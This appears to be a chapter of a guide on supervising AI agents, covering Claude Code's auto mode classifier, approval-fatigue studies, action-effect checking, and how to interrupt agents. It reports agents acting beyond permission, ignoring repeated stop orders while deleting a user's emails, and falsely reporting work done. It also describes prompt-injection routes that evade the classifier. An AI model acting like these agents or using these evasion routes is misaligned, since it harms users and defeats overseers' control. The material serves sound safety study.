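Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. Leaving out the explanations prevents the agent from arguing the classifier into a bad decision. Leaving out the results keeps instructions planted in a web page or file from reaching the classifier, and a separate check scans those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious. But the classifier may then lack facts it needs. If the agent tries to delete a job by its number, for example, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that number or made it up.

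The two stages are a compromise between blocking too much and too little. When Anthropic ran the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, but the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. In a separate test of 52 real cases in which an agent, trying to be helpful, had gone beyond what the user wanted, the fast filter missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%, or about nine cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history.

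With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be well above or below 17%. Anthropic called auto mode a big improvement for people who had switched off the prompts, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who was carefully checking every action. The August study tested how many people check carefully.

### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the study recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the command never ran.

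The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, but some of it may have another cause. Testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may have been less careful from the start. The early figure is just as worrying, because testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands even before they had seen many prompts. Fatigue can't fully explain this. Some testers may not have understood the commands, and others may never have read the prompts.

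There are several reasons to be cautious about the comparison. Anthropic sells the product, commissioned the study and benefits if people let its agents run for longer. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose if a command wiped out the files. A developer with months of work at stake might check more carefully. The comparison also counts only the dangerous commands each side caught, not the harmless ones they refused in the same sessions, so a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% figure from March suggests that auto mode wasn't doing that, but it comes from different data. The test commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably made them easier for the classifier to catch than the 52 real cases.

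The classifier also let through 116 (11%) of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic published three other kinds of evidence alongside the study:

- **Real sessions.** Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, against 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model did the grading, and users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.
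- **Attacks by Apollo Research.** This AI safety company inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. After Anthropic had strengthened the classifier in response, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.
- **Prompt injection.** Trajectory Labs, another outside company, made 720 attempts on each of three Claude models in auto mode. None succeeded. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with the permission checks off, so the models themselves account for nearly all of this result.

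In a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) agreed that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions constantly, but pointed to the 11% that it would have let through. Willison worries less about accidents than about prompt injection, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. In one attack that might succeed, a software package's instructions tell the agent to download some files with a helper program before running the tests. The request looks routine, but the helper program steals all the data it can reach. Willison couldn't see how any version of auto mode would stop this, and preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. The office manager's permissions table uses the same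 approach.

### What a person adds to the classifier

If people and classifiers make different mistakes, using both should be much safer than using either alone. We can check this for the tester study with Anthropic's figures. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and people refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
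|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone missed 116 commands, or 11.0%. Adding a person to every prompt would have reduced that only to 110, or about 10.4%.

People also caught a smaller share of the commands that the classifier missed (5.2%) than of those it blocked (14.6%). If the two had failed independently, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, not 6. Both probably missed some commands because those commands looked harmless.

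These figures come from people who had to answer every prompt. Someone who saw only the few commands a classifier flagged as doubtful would be less tired and might take them more seriously, but the study didn't test this.

### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Independent researchers have found a similar pattern in slower, more deliberate work. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents on public software projects in 2025. They divided each person's reviews into ten equal groups, from earliest to latest. Across all reviewers, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first group to 42.4% in the last, while the number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

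Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest stayed the same. The change seemed specific to agents. In January, reviewers on these projects approved agents' pull requests less often than other people's. By June, they approved agents' work more often than people's, by ten percentage points, and their approval of people's work had fallen.

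Yu and colleagues consider three explanations:

- The reviewers had learned from good experience that the agents deserved more trust.
- They were overloaded, so pull requests waited longer and eventually got through. The median time before a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5.
- They had become habituated and were inspecting the code less.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose the most also tended to cut their comments the most. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a reviewer who finds fewer faults will approve more and comment less, even if they read every line. All four of the main agents were updated during the period, and the researchers had no direct measure of whether the code improved. A reviewer's experience did predict approval much better than the date did, which is evidence against general improvement in the agents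 as the full explanation. But this finding doesn't show whether reviewers had good reason to trust the agents or had become careless. The tester study can distinguish the two, because everyone knew afterwards which command was dangerous.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't always review its actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The share who often approved actions this way ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

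Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and see more prompts. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to check the agents' requests less, so approval may be least effective where people delegate the most.

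The survey's respondents were volunteers, and some may not know how closely they read. If they overstate their care, the real figures are worse. Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed, were less likely to carelessly approve destructive commands or access to sensitive data. A diff gives a reviewer something definite to check, whereas a permission prompt often shows only a command.

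### Showing what an action would do

The text of a command can leave out what the command will actually do. "Make clean" is a standard command for deleting temporary files, but what it deletes depends on a separate file in the project. In one folder it might remove only files that the computer can recreate, while in another it might remove the source code and its whole history. A person or a classifier looking at the approval prompt would see the same two words in both cases.

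*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPER, a system that approves or refuses an agent's command based on its effects. CAPER saves a copy of the agent's working environment, then runs the command in isolation with the network switched off. It produces a short report of the files the command changed, the passwords it read and the connections it tried to make. A language model compares this report with the user's request. The changes stay if the model approves them; otherwise, CAPER restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

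Wu and colleagues compared CAPER with six existing systems on two sets of tasks. On 682 tasks from a published safety benchmark, 6.7% ended in harm with CAPER and at least 14.8% with each of the other systems. For the second set, they hid harmful behaviour inside tools that the user had asked the agent to run. Of these tasks, 7.8% ended in harm with CAPER and at least 35.3% with each of the others. Each dangerous task also had a safe version, with the same request and command but a harmless tool, and CAPER blocked only 1.0% of the safe versions.

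The low rate of false blocks depends on running the command. When Wu and colleagues instead had the model predict the effects from the command and the files it referred to, harm fell to 3.9%, but the prediction left the approver unsure, and it blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. If every blocked command went to a person, that many false alarms would bring back the long run of prompts that the classifier was meant to replace.

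Auto mode did badly on the hidden-tool tasks, which resemble the attack Willison described, with harm in 62.7% of cases. Wu and colleagues used other companies' models for both the agent and the classifier, so this isn't a fair measure of Anthropic's product as sold. But in one well-controlled comparison, which used the same two models inside Claude Code, replacing auto mode's classifier with CAPER cut harm from 62.7% to 6.9%.

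CAPER handles only shell commands, and it can't reverse anything that leaves the isolated environment. A tool could also behave well during the trial run and badly later, and the tests included no attacker who tried this. The approver was always a language model, so the experiments don't show whether people would make better decisions with the same report. The survey result about diffs gives some reason to expect that they would.

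The office manager could apply the idea to her merges. She would learn almost nothing from a prompt like "merge record 4127 into record 2210", but she would know to stop if she saw a report that the merge would replace one mobile number with another and combine two dates of birth. For an email, the finished draft already shows the effect, because the harm would come from what the customer reads.

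### Rationing a reviewer's attention

Better information won't help if there is too much of it to read. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited supply that each request reduces, and asks how many actions a system should send to a person for review.

Turan labelled 125 actions by a coding agent as safe, needing approval or forbidden, choosing many difficult cases on purpose. A scoring system, partly rules and partly a language model, rated the risk of each from 0 to 100. Actions above a chosen threshold went to a simulated reviewer and the rest ran automatically. The reviewer was perfectly reliable up to a set capacity, then became 2 percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. With *C* as the capacity and *n* as the number of requests so far, the reviewer's reliability is:

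*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

Sending too few actions to the reviewer lets dangerous ones run automatically, and sending too many wears the reviewer out. Turan tried three capacities, and sending an intermediate number of actions gave the best result for each.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
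|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker can exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. In the simulation, under a cautious policy that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after only 50 routine actions. It took about 100 to reach that success rate under a policy that sent 26%.

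These results come from a model of a reviewer, who tires because Turan assumed so. Turan states plainly that the finding follows from that assumption. No one has yet fitted the curve to real people, and all the results use the same 125 actions. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, which is far too generous if Anthropic's testers are any guide, since they caught only 17% early on. The exact percentages are therefore no use for setting a policy. The model is useful for showing that even a request the person answers correctly leaves them less attention for the next one.

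For the overnight job, with a capacity of 25, the formula gives an average reliability of about 35% for someone who reviews all 240 actions and about 94% for someone who reviews only the 40 emails. Real people would probably do worse in both cases, but the gap is a strong reason to keep the merges out of the queue.

### Approval points for the overnight job

Suppose 2 of the 240 actions are dangerous, and the office manager stays up to approve all 240. If she performs like the average tester, she has a 13.6% chance of catching each dangerous action and about a 2% chance of catching both. If both come after her fiftieth prompt, the chance of catching both falls to about 1 in 400.

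A classifier that catches 89% would stop both on about 79% of nights, so at least one would get through on about 21% of nights. If she also approved every action herself, she would answer 240 prompts and that figure would fall by one percentage point, to about 20%.

False alarms also matter when nobody is there to deal with them. At a rate of 0.4%, the classifier would block about one of the 238 harmless actions, and the agent would probably find another way. The fast filter alone, at 8.5%, would block about 20, which could reach auto mode's limit for a session and end the job before morning.

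These sums assume that the dangerous actions are as easy to recognise as the planted commands, and that the classifier would miss each of the two independently. Neither assumption holds for the father and son. The tool call that merges their records looks like every other merge, and a classifier that never receives the contents of the records cannot tell that they are different people. If it allows the merge, it may then allow an email that matches the merged record. The classifier would be more useful against an obvious departure from the task, such as exporting the customer table, but her permissions already block that.

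She therefore needs approval points that put the right information in front of her while she is awake. She could choose three:

1. **The plan, at 11 pm.** Before changing anything, the agent lists the pairs it intends to merge, with the weakest matches at the top. She checks that it has understood the matching rule and reads the first ten pairs. If she finds a father and son among them, she corrects the rule before the agent starts.
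2. **The emails, at 7 am.** She reads all 40 drafts before anything else, because sending them is the only irreversible step. Each draft appears beside the two original records, with any details that differed marked. A simple script puts first the customers who share an address, phone number or email address with someone else.
3. **The doubtful pairs, later that day.** The agent may have set aside up to 30. They can wait, since leaving two records separate for another day does little harm. Doing them first would mean reading the last drafts after more than 50 other decisions.

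The agent merges the remaining pairs without asking, and she can use the backup to undo mistakes. She sets no "ask" rules for the night, because a prompt at 2 am would only stop the job.

The 40 drafts still require many similar decisions, and nearly all of the drafts will be fine. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone take a second look after a long series of approvals. In a small office, a colleague could read half of the drafts and the office manager the other half. If the manager approves her 20 in two minutes, the colleague should read those too before anyone sends them.

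## Following the work and deciding when to step in

The office manager will approve the plan at 11 pm and read the drafts at 7 am. Between those times, problems may come up that she would want to know about or that the agent can't settle without her.

### Reports, alerts, logs and questions

Someone who isn't watching a job can learn about it in four ways:

- **Status reports.** The agent summarises its progress, for example "120 merges done, 9 pairs set aside". A report is quick to read, but it contains only what the agent put in it.
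- **Alerts.** The harness sends a message when something it measures crosses a limit, such as 20 minutes without a completed merge. An alert can wake a sleeping person, but only for a problem that somebody defined in advance.
- **Logs.** The harness's record of tool calls doesn't depend on the agent's account of events, but somebody has to read it, and for this job it would run to at least 240 entries.
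- **Questions.** The agent asks for a decision and either waits or works on something else. It can ask only about problems it has recognised.

Reports and questions both come from the agent, so one misunderstanding can make both unreliable. If the agent mistakes the father and son for one person, it will report merging their records as a success and see no reason to ask about it. Alerts and logs come from the harness, so they are useful for checking the agent's account. If the agent reports 200 merges and the database recorded 185, a short script can find the difference before the office manager reads the report.

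### Which failures people notice

Agents do sometimes report work they haven't done. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026. With the help of a language model, they found 4,367 posts in which a user described an agent carrying out a task in a way the user hadn't expected. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, sorted these failures into 23 kinds and named the resulting classification MANDATE. The six most common kinds were:

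| Kind of failure | What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded or idle execution | Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Instruction violation | Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Execution deviation | Departed from the expected plan | 11.5% |
| Execution misrepresentation | Reported actions it had not taken | 10.3% |
| Resource inefficiency | Used far more time or money than the task justified | 9.1% |
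| Unsanctioned scope expansion | Did work outside the task | 7.5% |

In one post, a user described finding that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so. A similar mistake in the overnight job would leave a duplicate record in the database, and the report would not show it.

These shares don't show how often each failure happens. The posts came mostly from communities interested in coding, people tend to post about unusual or annoying experiences, and they can't report failures they didn't notice. Mittal and colleagues therefore also surveyed 73 experienced users. Each participant read short scenarios for five kinds of failure, reported whether they had experienced each one, and rated how serious and noticeable it was. How often a failure appeared on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many participants had experienced it.

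Participants tended to judge more severe failures harder to notice. Across the 23 kinds of failure, the correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61. Bypassing a security control scored 4.24 out of 5 for severity, while stopping before the task was finished scored 2.35. Other severe failures that were hard to notice included claiming to have done work that wasn't done and taking a consequential action without asking.

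About half of the survey's ratings came from people who had never experienced the failure they were rating, so it measured expectations as much as experience. Each kind of failure also received only 14 to 17 ratings. People who had experienced a failure tended to rate it as less serious and easier to notice than did people who only thought it plausible. Imagination may therefore explain part of the pattern, since an unfamiliar danger can seem both worse and harder to spot. But there is also a bias in the other direction, because anyone who had suffered a failure without noticing it would have answered that they had never experienced it.

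If the pattern holds, someone who waits for obvious signs of trouble will mostly catch the milder failures. Reading the full log isn't a practical alternative, because it lists events in order and the user has to work out which part of the task each belongs to. Mittal and colleagues suggest grouping actions by goal and showing users evidence from the system itself, such as screenshots, instead of the agent's summary. They haven't tested these designs. For the overnight job, the log entries could be grouped by customer.

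### Waiting beside a running agent

People who stay at their desks also find agents hard to follow. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 daily users of agents at a large technology company about waits of between 15 seconds and several minutes. One participant said that a run might take "five seconds, or like an hour", which left them no good way to decide what to do in the meantime.

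Ten of the 12 participants often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But participants mostly found the running record of the agent's reasoning unreadable, and one often missed the end of a run despite watching for it. People who switched to something else had to keep track of both that and the agent, which might finish, stall or need an answer at any moment.

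Pu and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, then built Sidecar, a panel beside the main conversation. It lists decisions the agent has made that the user never specified, suggests ideas to explore and answers questions about the run, but it can't change the agent's work. Sixteen people used an agent to make short videos or simple web tools, once with Sidecar and once without. The typical wait was a little over a minute. Participants spent 35% of their waiting time in other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13% with it. While the agent was still working, six participants discovered decisions they didn't want.

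This took more effort, with the median rating for mental demand doubling from 2.5 to 5 out of 7, and many participants paid more attention to the panel than to the code. The tasks were also invented, each session lasted about an hour, and the study measured attention and opinions, not how many mistakes people caught. Still, it suggests that a status report could usefully include decisions the agent made on its own. The office manager would learn more from "I treated phone numbers with and without the country code as the same" than from a count of completed merges.

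### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the largest study of how people supervise agents in practice. It divided records of interactive Claude Code sessions into turns. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic attributes this to new users approving each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

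This is plausible, but other factors could explain some of the change. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so people may have been slow to find the setting they preferred. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The data on experience covered only people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day and may have been a different sort of user from the start. And a higher interruption rate doesn't show that people interrupted at the right moments, since Anthropic had no count of the problems they missed.

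In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code also stopped by itself to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it asked more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reasons for stopping were to offer a choice between approaches (35%), to collect diagnostic information or test results (21%), to clarify a vague request (13%) and to ask for missing credentials or access (12%). People interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%.

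The model Claude classified both the complexity of the tasks and the reasons for stopping. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may have asked unnecessary questions or failed to stop when it should have. All the data came from one company's product, which people used overwhelmingly for software. The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, so these results mostly describe people who were close enough to the screen to interrupt. Even at the 99.9th percentile, turns in early January lasted only a little over 45 minutes, far less than an overnight run.

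Later figures suggest that people are delegating larger jobs. Johnston and colleagues found a nearly tenfold rise, over the first half of 2026, in the share of individual Codex users who had requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. Virtualization Review's *Codex study points to works agentic AI future with some surprises* (2026) notes that a model estimated these durations and that the data came only from people who had allowed OpenAI to train on their requests. The durations also describe a person's working time, which may be much longer than the agent's. The figures don't show whether people supervise the larger jobs any differently.

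### When a question is worth asking

Agents can ask their users too many questions or too few. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) bases the decision to ask on probabilities and the drawbacks of each option. It describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar with its best guess filled in.

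The program can do nothing, ask the user or act, and the value of each option depends on whether the user wants the service. In Horvitz's method, the program weights these values by their probabilities and chooses the option with the highest expected value. This gives two thresholds for the probability that the user wants the service. The program does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one. The thresholds depend on the user's circumstances. An unwanted calendar is more annoying to somebody who is concentrating on other work, so the program should be surer before it opens one.

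For a delegated task, the agent usually has to choose between asking and acting on its best guess. Let *p* be the chance that the guess is wrong, *L* the cost of a wrong guess and *c* the cost of asking. Guessing costs *p* × *L* on average. Asking costs *c* whatever the answer turns out to be, so the agent should ask when:

*p* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / *L*

Suppose the agent doesn't know whether a phone number with a country code matches the same number without one. The office manager would need 5 minutes to read the question, look at some examples and reply. A wrong guess would mean 120 minutes of rework. The threshold is 5/120, or about 4%, so the agent should ask unless it is at least 96% sure.

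The rule assumes that she will answer correctly and that the agent knows how likely it is to be wrong. An agent that puts its chance of error at 2% when it is really 10% won't ask, and its guesses will lose her 12 minutes on average instead of 5. Overconfidence seems common, since 13 of the 17 people who rated it in the MANDATE survey had experienced it. Mittal and colleagues counted 276 complaints among the Reddit reports that an agent had taken a consequential action without asking, and only 81 that it had asked when it should have carried on.

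More recent work applies the same reasoning to language models. *Value of Information* (2026) has the agent consider several possible questions. For each, the agent estimates how much the answer would improve its decision, then subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest score, or acts if no score is above zero. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), an assistant that makes a similar comparison completed more tasks and asked fewer questions than the alternatives.

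### When nobody is awake to answer

For long jobs, *LHAW* (2026) identifies two costs besides the interruption itself: work stops while the agent waits for a reply, and too many questions wear away the user's confidence. Waiting is by far the larger cost overnight. If the agent stops to ask a question just after the office manager falls asleep, it could wait 480 minutes. Counting each of those minutes the same as a minute of rework gives these thresholds:

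| When the agent asks | Cost of asking | Ask if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
| 11 pm, while she is awake | 5 minutes | 4% |
| Just after she falls asleep | 485 minutes | 404%, so never |
| 5.05 am | 120 minutes | 100%, so never |
| 6.30 am | 35 minutes | 29% |
| Any time, if the wait delays nothing | 5 minutes | 4% |

For a job that involves customers' personal details, the formula gives absurd advice: the agent should guess for most of the night, even if it is almost certain to be wrong. The problem is the values used for idle time and mistakes. A minute in which software sits idle is usually worth less than a minute of a person's time. If it is worth a tenth as much, the threshold for asking a question at the start of the night falls from 404% to 44%. A mistake may also do far more harm than two hours of rework. If the office manager would give up 200 hours of work to avoid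 disclosing one customer's details to another, the threshold is 485/12,000, or about 4% again, even with idle time counted at full value.

The best solution is in the last row of the table. The office manager already uses it for doubtful pairs, having instructed the agent to list them for her while it carries on with the others. This won't work for a question that affects every merge, such as whether country codes matter, because the agent may have little else to work on.

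Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model this problem with separate penalties for notifying a person, taking up their time and each period of delay. In their model, an agent that lacks some information can ask for it, search existing records, or work on parts of the task that don't need it. They prove that having other work to do can be a reason to ask sooner, because the person can answer while the agent works. The agent should therefore read the whole list at 11 pm and send the office manager its questions before she goes to bed, even if it won't need some of the answers until 4 am.

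An agent can spare the person a question by searching for the answer itself, but each failed search makes another less worthwhile. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the records contain the answer, and a search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 25% chance of success. If it fails, the answer is less likely to be there, so the second has a 17% chance and the third 10%. The agent can also ask first, keep searching, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer before the person gets to it.

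With several agents, each question also delays the others. Wang and colleagues show that no method that scores each task separately can always rank questions best, because the right order depends on what else is in the queue. Their method instead estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its cost was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible, and 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask. It also had the lowest average cost in a small trial with real language models doing purchasing tasks.

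The model assumes that every answer is correct and that the system starts with the true probability that a search will succeed. It also assumes the person is equally likely to be available in every period, regardless of what happened in the last. The assumption about availability suits a manager who checks messages between meetings, but not one who is asleep for eight hours.

### When to take over and when to hand back

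A person who sees an agent make a mistake must decide whether to correct the mistake and let the agent continue, or to take over the work. The answer depends partly on whether one mistake makes another more likely. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models errors that come in clusters, because an agent that misreads its situation may base its next steps on the misreading.

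In its simplest form, the model has a baseline error rate and adds a fixed amount to it after every error. Each addition then fades with time. Statisticians call this a Hawkes process:

*rate now* = *μ* + the sum, over all past errors, of *α* × *e*^(−*β* × *time since that error*)

Here *μ* is the baseline error rate, *α* is the amount each error adds to the rate and *β* determines how quickly that addition fades. With a baseline of 0.1 errors per hour, an addition of 0.6 and a decay rate of 1 per hour, the rate just after a first error is 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 per hour. The chance of another error within the next hour is then about 38%, compared with 10% for an agent that has made none. The rate falls to 0.2 when the addition has shrunk to 0.1, which takes ln(6), or about 1.8 hours. If a second error comes an hour after the first, the two additions overlap, so the rate jumps to 0.92 and takes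 about 2.1 hours to return to 0.2.

This gives a rough rule for when to take over. Suppose an error takes five hours to repair and the person would prevent every error while in charge. An hour of supervision saves more time than it takes whenever the error rate is above one in five hours, or 0.2 per hour. The person would take over after the first error and hand control back about 1.8 hours later if nothing else went wrong. If each handover also takes time, it makes sense to wait for a somewhat higher rate before taking over and a lower one before handing back.

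Yan and colleagues used two sets of real agent records to test whether past errors help predict future ones. The first, AgentLogs, contains sessions by coding agents on public software projects. In one session, an agent tried to read a file from the wrong location, and three minutes later it wrongly reported that a setup step was missing. The researchers fitted their model to 85 sessions and tested it on 78 others, which contained 52 errors. It predicted the timing of errors better than a model that ignored past errors. Its log likelihood was 10.0 units higher (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6), which is equivalent to making each error about 21% more likely under the model. A version of the model also did better on the second set, ODCV-Bench, which had 950 runs of simulated workplace tasks.

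The AgentLogs result is less certain than the interval suggests. Only eight of the 78 test sessions had more than one error, so there was little clustering to predict. The researchers had already tried other settings and a smaller test set, on which the improvement could have been due to chance. They also describe their error labels as provisional.

Even if errors cluster, one may not cause the next. Some tasks are harder, and an agent working on a hard task will make several mistakes whether or not they affect each other. The comparison model allowed for the project, the length of the session and to some extent the type of AI model, but not for the difficulty of each task. An error is a reason to pay attention in either case, but the difference matters more when a person is deciding whether to hand the work back to the agent. If the first error caused the others, the person can correct it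 and return the work, but if the task is too hard for the agent, the errors will start again. And if the mistake is still in the agent's notes or the database, waiting 1.8 hours won't remove it.

Yan and colleagues tested their takeover policy only in simulation. A program learned when to switch control between a person and an AI, using a score that rewarded project quality and penalised risk, labour and switching. The learned policy scored better than leaving either one in charge throughout. When the simulated errors had half their usual tendency to cluster, a project that began under AI control spent 0.9% of its time under human control. This rose to 46% at the usual tendency and 74% at one and a half times that. The right amount of supervision therefore depends heavily on how strongly errors cluster, which is hard to estimate from a few dozen real errors. The simulation also assumed that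 human checking reduces follow-on errors and that the supervisor sees every error promptly.

The office manager won't see an error promptly at 2 am, and an alert might not help, because she might need about 15 minutes to wake up, log in and understand the problem. In the AgentLogs analysis, Yan and colleagues set the added risk after an error to fade over a few minutes, not hours. Even with the slowest fading they allowed, less than 1% of that risk would remain after 15 minutes, so any follow-on errors would probably have happened by then. She can use the clustering in the morning instead, by having a script mark every error in the log and put the merges and drafts that came soon after one at the top of her pile.

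## Stopping or redirecting an agent mid-task

An interruption is any pause, stop, correction or change of goal made while a task is running. Whoever steps in has to choose a method. Some work only if the model cooperates, and even those that don't need its cooperation can leave things running.

### Five ways to interrupt

| Method | Who or what enforces it | How soon it acts | What it can leave behind |
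|---|---|---|---|
| Send the model a message | Nobody, since the model has to read it and comply | At the model's next step, at the earliest | Everything, if the model carries on |
| Pause the agent | The harness | Usually before the next tool call | The current tool call, sub-agents and scheduled jobs |
| End the process | The operating system | Almost at once | Half-finished changes, background commands, and work on other machines |
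| Revoke its credentials | Each service the agent uses | When the service next checks them | The agent itself, with any other access it has |
| Halt a whole group of agents | A central system that all of them depend on | From seconds to minutes | Commands already running, and agents outside the system |

A pause that takes effect between tool calls has to wait for the current call to finish. If the agent merges one pair of records per call, it will stop after at most one more pair. If it is running a script that merges 50 pairs, it may not stop until the script finishes.

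Ending the process is faster but can leave a task half done. Suppose a merge copies the duplicate's orders to the original record and then deletes the duplicate. If the office manager ends the process between these steps, both records will contain the orders. Databases can prevent this by treating the steps as a single transaction, which either completes or has no effect. But ending the process won't stop an email that the agent has already handed to the mail server, because the server sends it independently.

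Revoking an agent's credentials is useful when the person overseeing it can't reach the computer it runs on. But this also stops the agent from cleaning up, and sub-agents with their own credentials may keep working.

How fast a stop needs to be depends on how much the agent can do in the meantime. ClawBeat's *'I broke something'* (2026), which summarises a TechRadar report, describes a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that rate, a stop that took 35 seconds would allow nearly 17,000 deletions. The overnight job averages one action every two minutes, so the same delay would allow one more action about 30% of the time.

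### Why a message is the weakest stop

If the harness refuses every further tool call, the agent can't do anything else through it, even if the model keeps writing requests to merge records. A message telling the agent to stop is less reliable. It may have to wait until a long command finishes, and the model then has to notice it, understand whether "stop" means this action or the whole job, and comply. A stop message can therefore fail even if the agent doesn't resist it.

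In February 2026 Summer Yue, who leads AI alignment work at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so, but it began deleting anyway. Willison (2026) reproduced her account and described her screenshot of the conversation. Between 6.00 and 6.03 pm she asked the agent what it was doing, told it not to do that, and then twice told it to stop. The agent kept issuing commands, one of them with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, and wrote that she "had to RUN to my Mac mini", the computer it was running on. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that she stopped it only by ending all the processes there.

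The public evidence comes mostly from Yue. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* points out that nobody has published the session's logs or a technical investigation by OpenClaw's developers. Accounts of the damage differ. The Daily Star reported that the agent had binned or archived hundreds of emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them.

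Yue attributes the lost instruction to compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When a long job fills the window, the harness replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. The agent had worked well on a small test inbox, but Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. She believes that the agent then lost her instruction to wait but could still delete emails.

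Compaction doesn't obviously explain why her orders to stop also failed, since she sent them during the deletions. The orders may have waited behind other commands, or the model may have read them and carried on. CoClaw reports that OpenClaw's documentation lists phrases such as "stop" and "that's enough" as ways to interrupt the agent. None of the messages in the screenshot consisted of either phrase alone, so the software may have passed them to the model as ordinary text. Without the logs, outsiders can't tell which happened.

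When Yue asked the agent afterwards whether it remembered her instruction, it said that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. This reply is poor evidence for or against the compaction explanation, though it seems to contradict it. Yue had just repeated the instruction in her question, and a model can produce a plausible confession without any record of why it acted as it did.

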